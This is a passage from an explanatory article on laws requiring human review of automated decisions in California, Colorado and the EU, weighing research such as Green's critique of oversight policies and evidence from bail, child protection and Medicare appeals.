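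Enforcement may be weak. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can act against employers, but the civil penalty is $500 per violation. A critical article in the National Law Review points out that employees can't sue under the law for lost wages or emotional distress. But they may be able to seek penalties on the state's behalf under a separate California statute.

### California's privacy rules and Colorado's right to review

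Human review helps determine whether California's privacy rules apply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), for human review to count, the reviewer must understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Firms that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

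People generally have a right to opt out of covered automated decisions, but a firm may be exempt if it offers a suitable appeal to a human. A firm can therefore involve a qualified person in the original decision or, in some cases, let people appeal to one afterwards. Relying on appeals takes less staff time if few people appeal, but it leaves most decisions unchecked.

Colorado's SB 26-189 also relies on review after the decision. It was signed in May 2026 to replace the state's earlier AI law, and from 1 January 2027 it sets duties for technology that materially influences consequential decisions. After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to explain the technology's role in plain language. The affected person can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human meaningfully review and reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That qualification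 could matter a lot for a firm that rejects thousands of applicants a week.

A federal court order limits enforcement of the Colorado law for now. The US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the earlier law in April 2026, and on 27 April the court approved an agreement that also covers its replacement. Colorado's attorney general may not open an investigation or bring a case over any violation that occurs before the court rules on a request to block the law, or within 14 days after the ruling. The plaintiff can make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations, which the state was still writing in autumn 2026.

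If the court hasn't ruled by January, the attorney general won't be able to act against a firm for breaking the law that month. But the order doesn't strike down the law, so its duties still begin on schedule.

### Does anyone check the overrides?

None of these provisions requires an organisation to find out whether its overrides improve decisions. The AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and keep their automatic logs for at least six months, and Colorado requires records for three years. Such records might show how often staff disagreed with a system, but in the bail study the number of overrides was a poor guide to their quality.

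California's SB 947 does not require employers to test reviewers with cases that contain known mistakes. Suppose a reviewer confirms all 200 dismissals that the software recommends in a year. The software may have been right every time, or she may have stopped reading the files. Her employer could find out by adding 20 test cases with known mistakes without telling her. If she approved 15 of them, the review would clearly be failing, however carefully the employer had documented it.

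An organisation that measured its overrides might find that reviewers reversed unfavourable decisions more often for some groups of employees than for others. In the United States, it would then have to correct the disparity within the limits that discrimination law places on using race or sex.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies. He found that they typically banned solely automated decisions, protected officials' discretion to override algorithms, or required officials' involvement to be meaningful. He argues that a ban on solely automated decisions invites token human involvement, and that the other two approaches require something people can't reliably do. Research shows that people struggle to judge an algorithm's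 accuracy, to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and to override without introducing their own errors and biases.

Green's second objection is that human oversight policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that official, even though nobody could have overseen the algorithm well.

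Spatola, who studies how people use AI, shares the concern about token review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". He reports that in his own research, systems that gave direct answers instead of helping people deliberate were associated with greater reliance over time. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The Polish colonoscopy study raised a similar worry about lost vigilance. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system.

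The evidence from bail and child protection only partly supports Green. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions than the algorithm, although the law allowed them to make better ones. But the judge in Dane County did better than the tool's recommendations, and Allegheny's screeners partly made up for a serious software fault. People can sometimes do what oversight laws require, but a legislature can't assume that they will, which is a strong reason to demand evidence from each agency.

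It is harder to test whether oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable, since nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it couldn't promise human review. SCHUFA's defence is at least one example of the tactic, because the company tried to avoid responsibility for its scores by pointing to its clients' decisions. California's privacy rules give firms a similar incentive, since they can avoid some duties by adding a reviewer. The rules define who counts as a reviewer to prevent abuse, but a regulator would have to check what reviewers actually do.

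### Justifying the system first

Green would make institutions, rather than individual officials, mainly responsible for preventing harm. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm suited the decision and that evidence supported any human oversight it planned. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

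A county that wanted a tool like Allegheny's would have to explain why a prediction of foster placement should influence which calls it investigates. If it also claimed that supervisors would catch the tool's mistakes, it could test the supervisors beforehand on realistic calls, some with wrong scores. If they missed most of the wrong scores, the county would have a reason to change the process or abandon the tool.

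California's privacy rules already require risk assessments, and the AI Act will require some deployers to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. But an organisation can complete these assessments without running a trial of its reviewers or getting public approval.

Prior approval also has limits. The Allegheny fault appeared once the tool was in use, so a county would still need people or automatic checks to catch later failures. Demanding strong evidence could also delay a beneficial tool. Allegheny's seems to have improved on what staff did without it. Finally, Green's proposal concerns government, and a private employer has no obvious democratic body to approve its software, though a regulator or a union might partly fill that role.

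### Reasons for review besides accuracy

A human reviewer may be valuable even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate. In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) describe several roles a person can play in an automated system, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the people affected and giving somebody responsibility for the result. They argue that lawmakers should be clear about which role they want, because each role needs different powers and working conditions.

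The argument from dignity is that a person who may lose a job or a home deserves consideration from another human being. Error rates can't refute this, but surveys can show whether people feel they have been treated fairly. In an online experiment for *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge management decisions made by a human or an algorithm. They considered the algorithm less fair than the human at hiring and evaluating workers, but about as fair at assigning and scheduling work.

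That supports human involvement in hiring and dismissal more than in drawing up a rota. But the decisions were hypothetical, and Lee compared human decisions with algorithmic ones without testing algorithmic decisions that a human had reviewed. A dismissed driver might feel no better treated if she learned that somebody had spent eight seconds on her file. In its reading of Article 22, the Court of Justice stressed the risks of automated processing, such as discrimination and error, more than dignity, so it still matters whether reviewers reduce those risks.

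Contestability means that people can challenge a decision and get an answer. A challenge can add information that neither the algorithm nor the original decision-maker had, such as proof that a debt belongs to somebody else. The reviewer then has an easier task than the bail judges did, because she can check a specific claim instead of trying to predict better than the algorithm from much the same information.

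*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), by the health policy organisation KFF, examines private Medicare plans in the United States. Patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of refusals to approve treatment, and insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80 percent of the appealed refusals. This doesn't imply that most refusals were wrong, because people presumably appeal when they have a good case. The figures also don't separate automated refusals from others. They suggest that a right to appeal can correct many decisions but doesn't help the many people who never use it.

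People also need to know what to challenge. OQ suspected that some of her data was wrong, but she couldn't tell how much it had affected her score. Explanations and access to data are therefore as important as the reviewer when someone contests a decision.

The argument for accountability is that somebody should have to answer for a harmful decision. But making one person answerable can distort that person's choices. Fear of blame may have distorted the decisions of the bail judges in Kentucky and of the judges facing re-election in the mid-Atlantic city. Another danger, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a human operator who had little control over it.

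Holding the organisation responsible avoids some of these problems. Under SB 947, the employer has to defend the dismissal and can't avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer. But the civil penalty is $500, so some employers may find it cheaper to risk a violation than to pay for a careful review.
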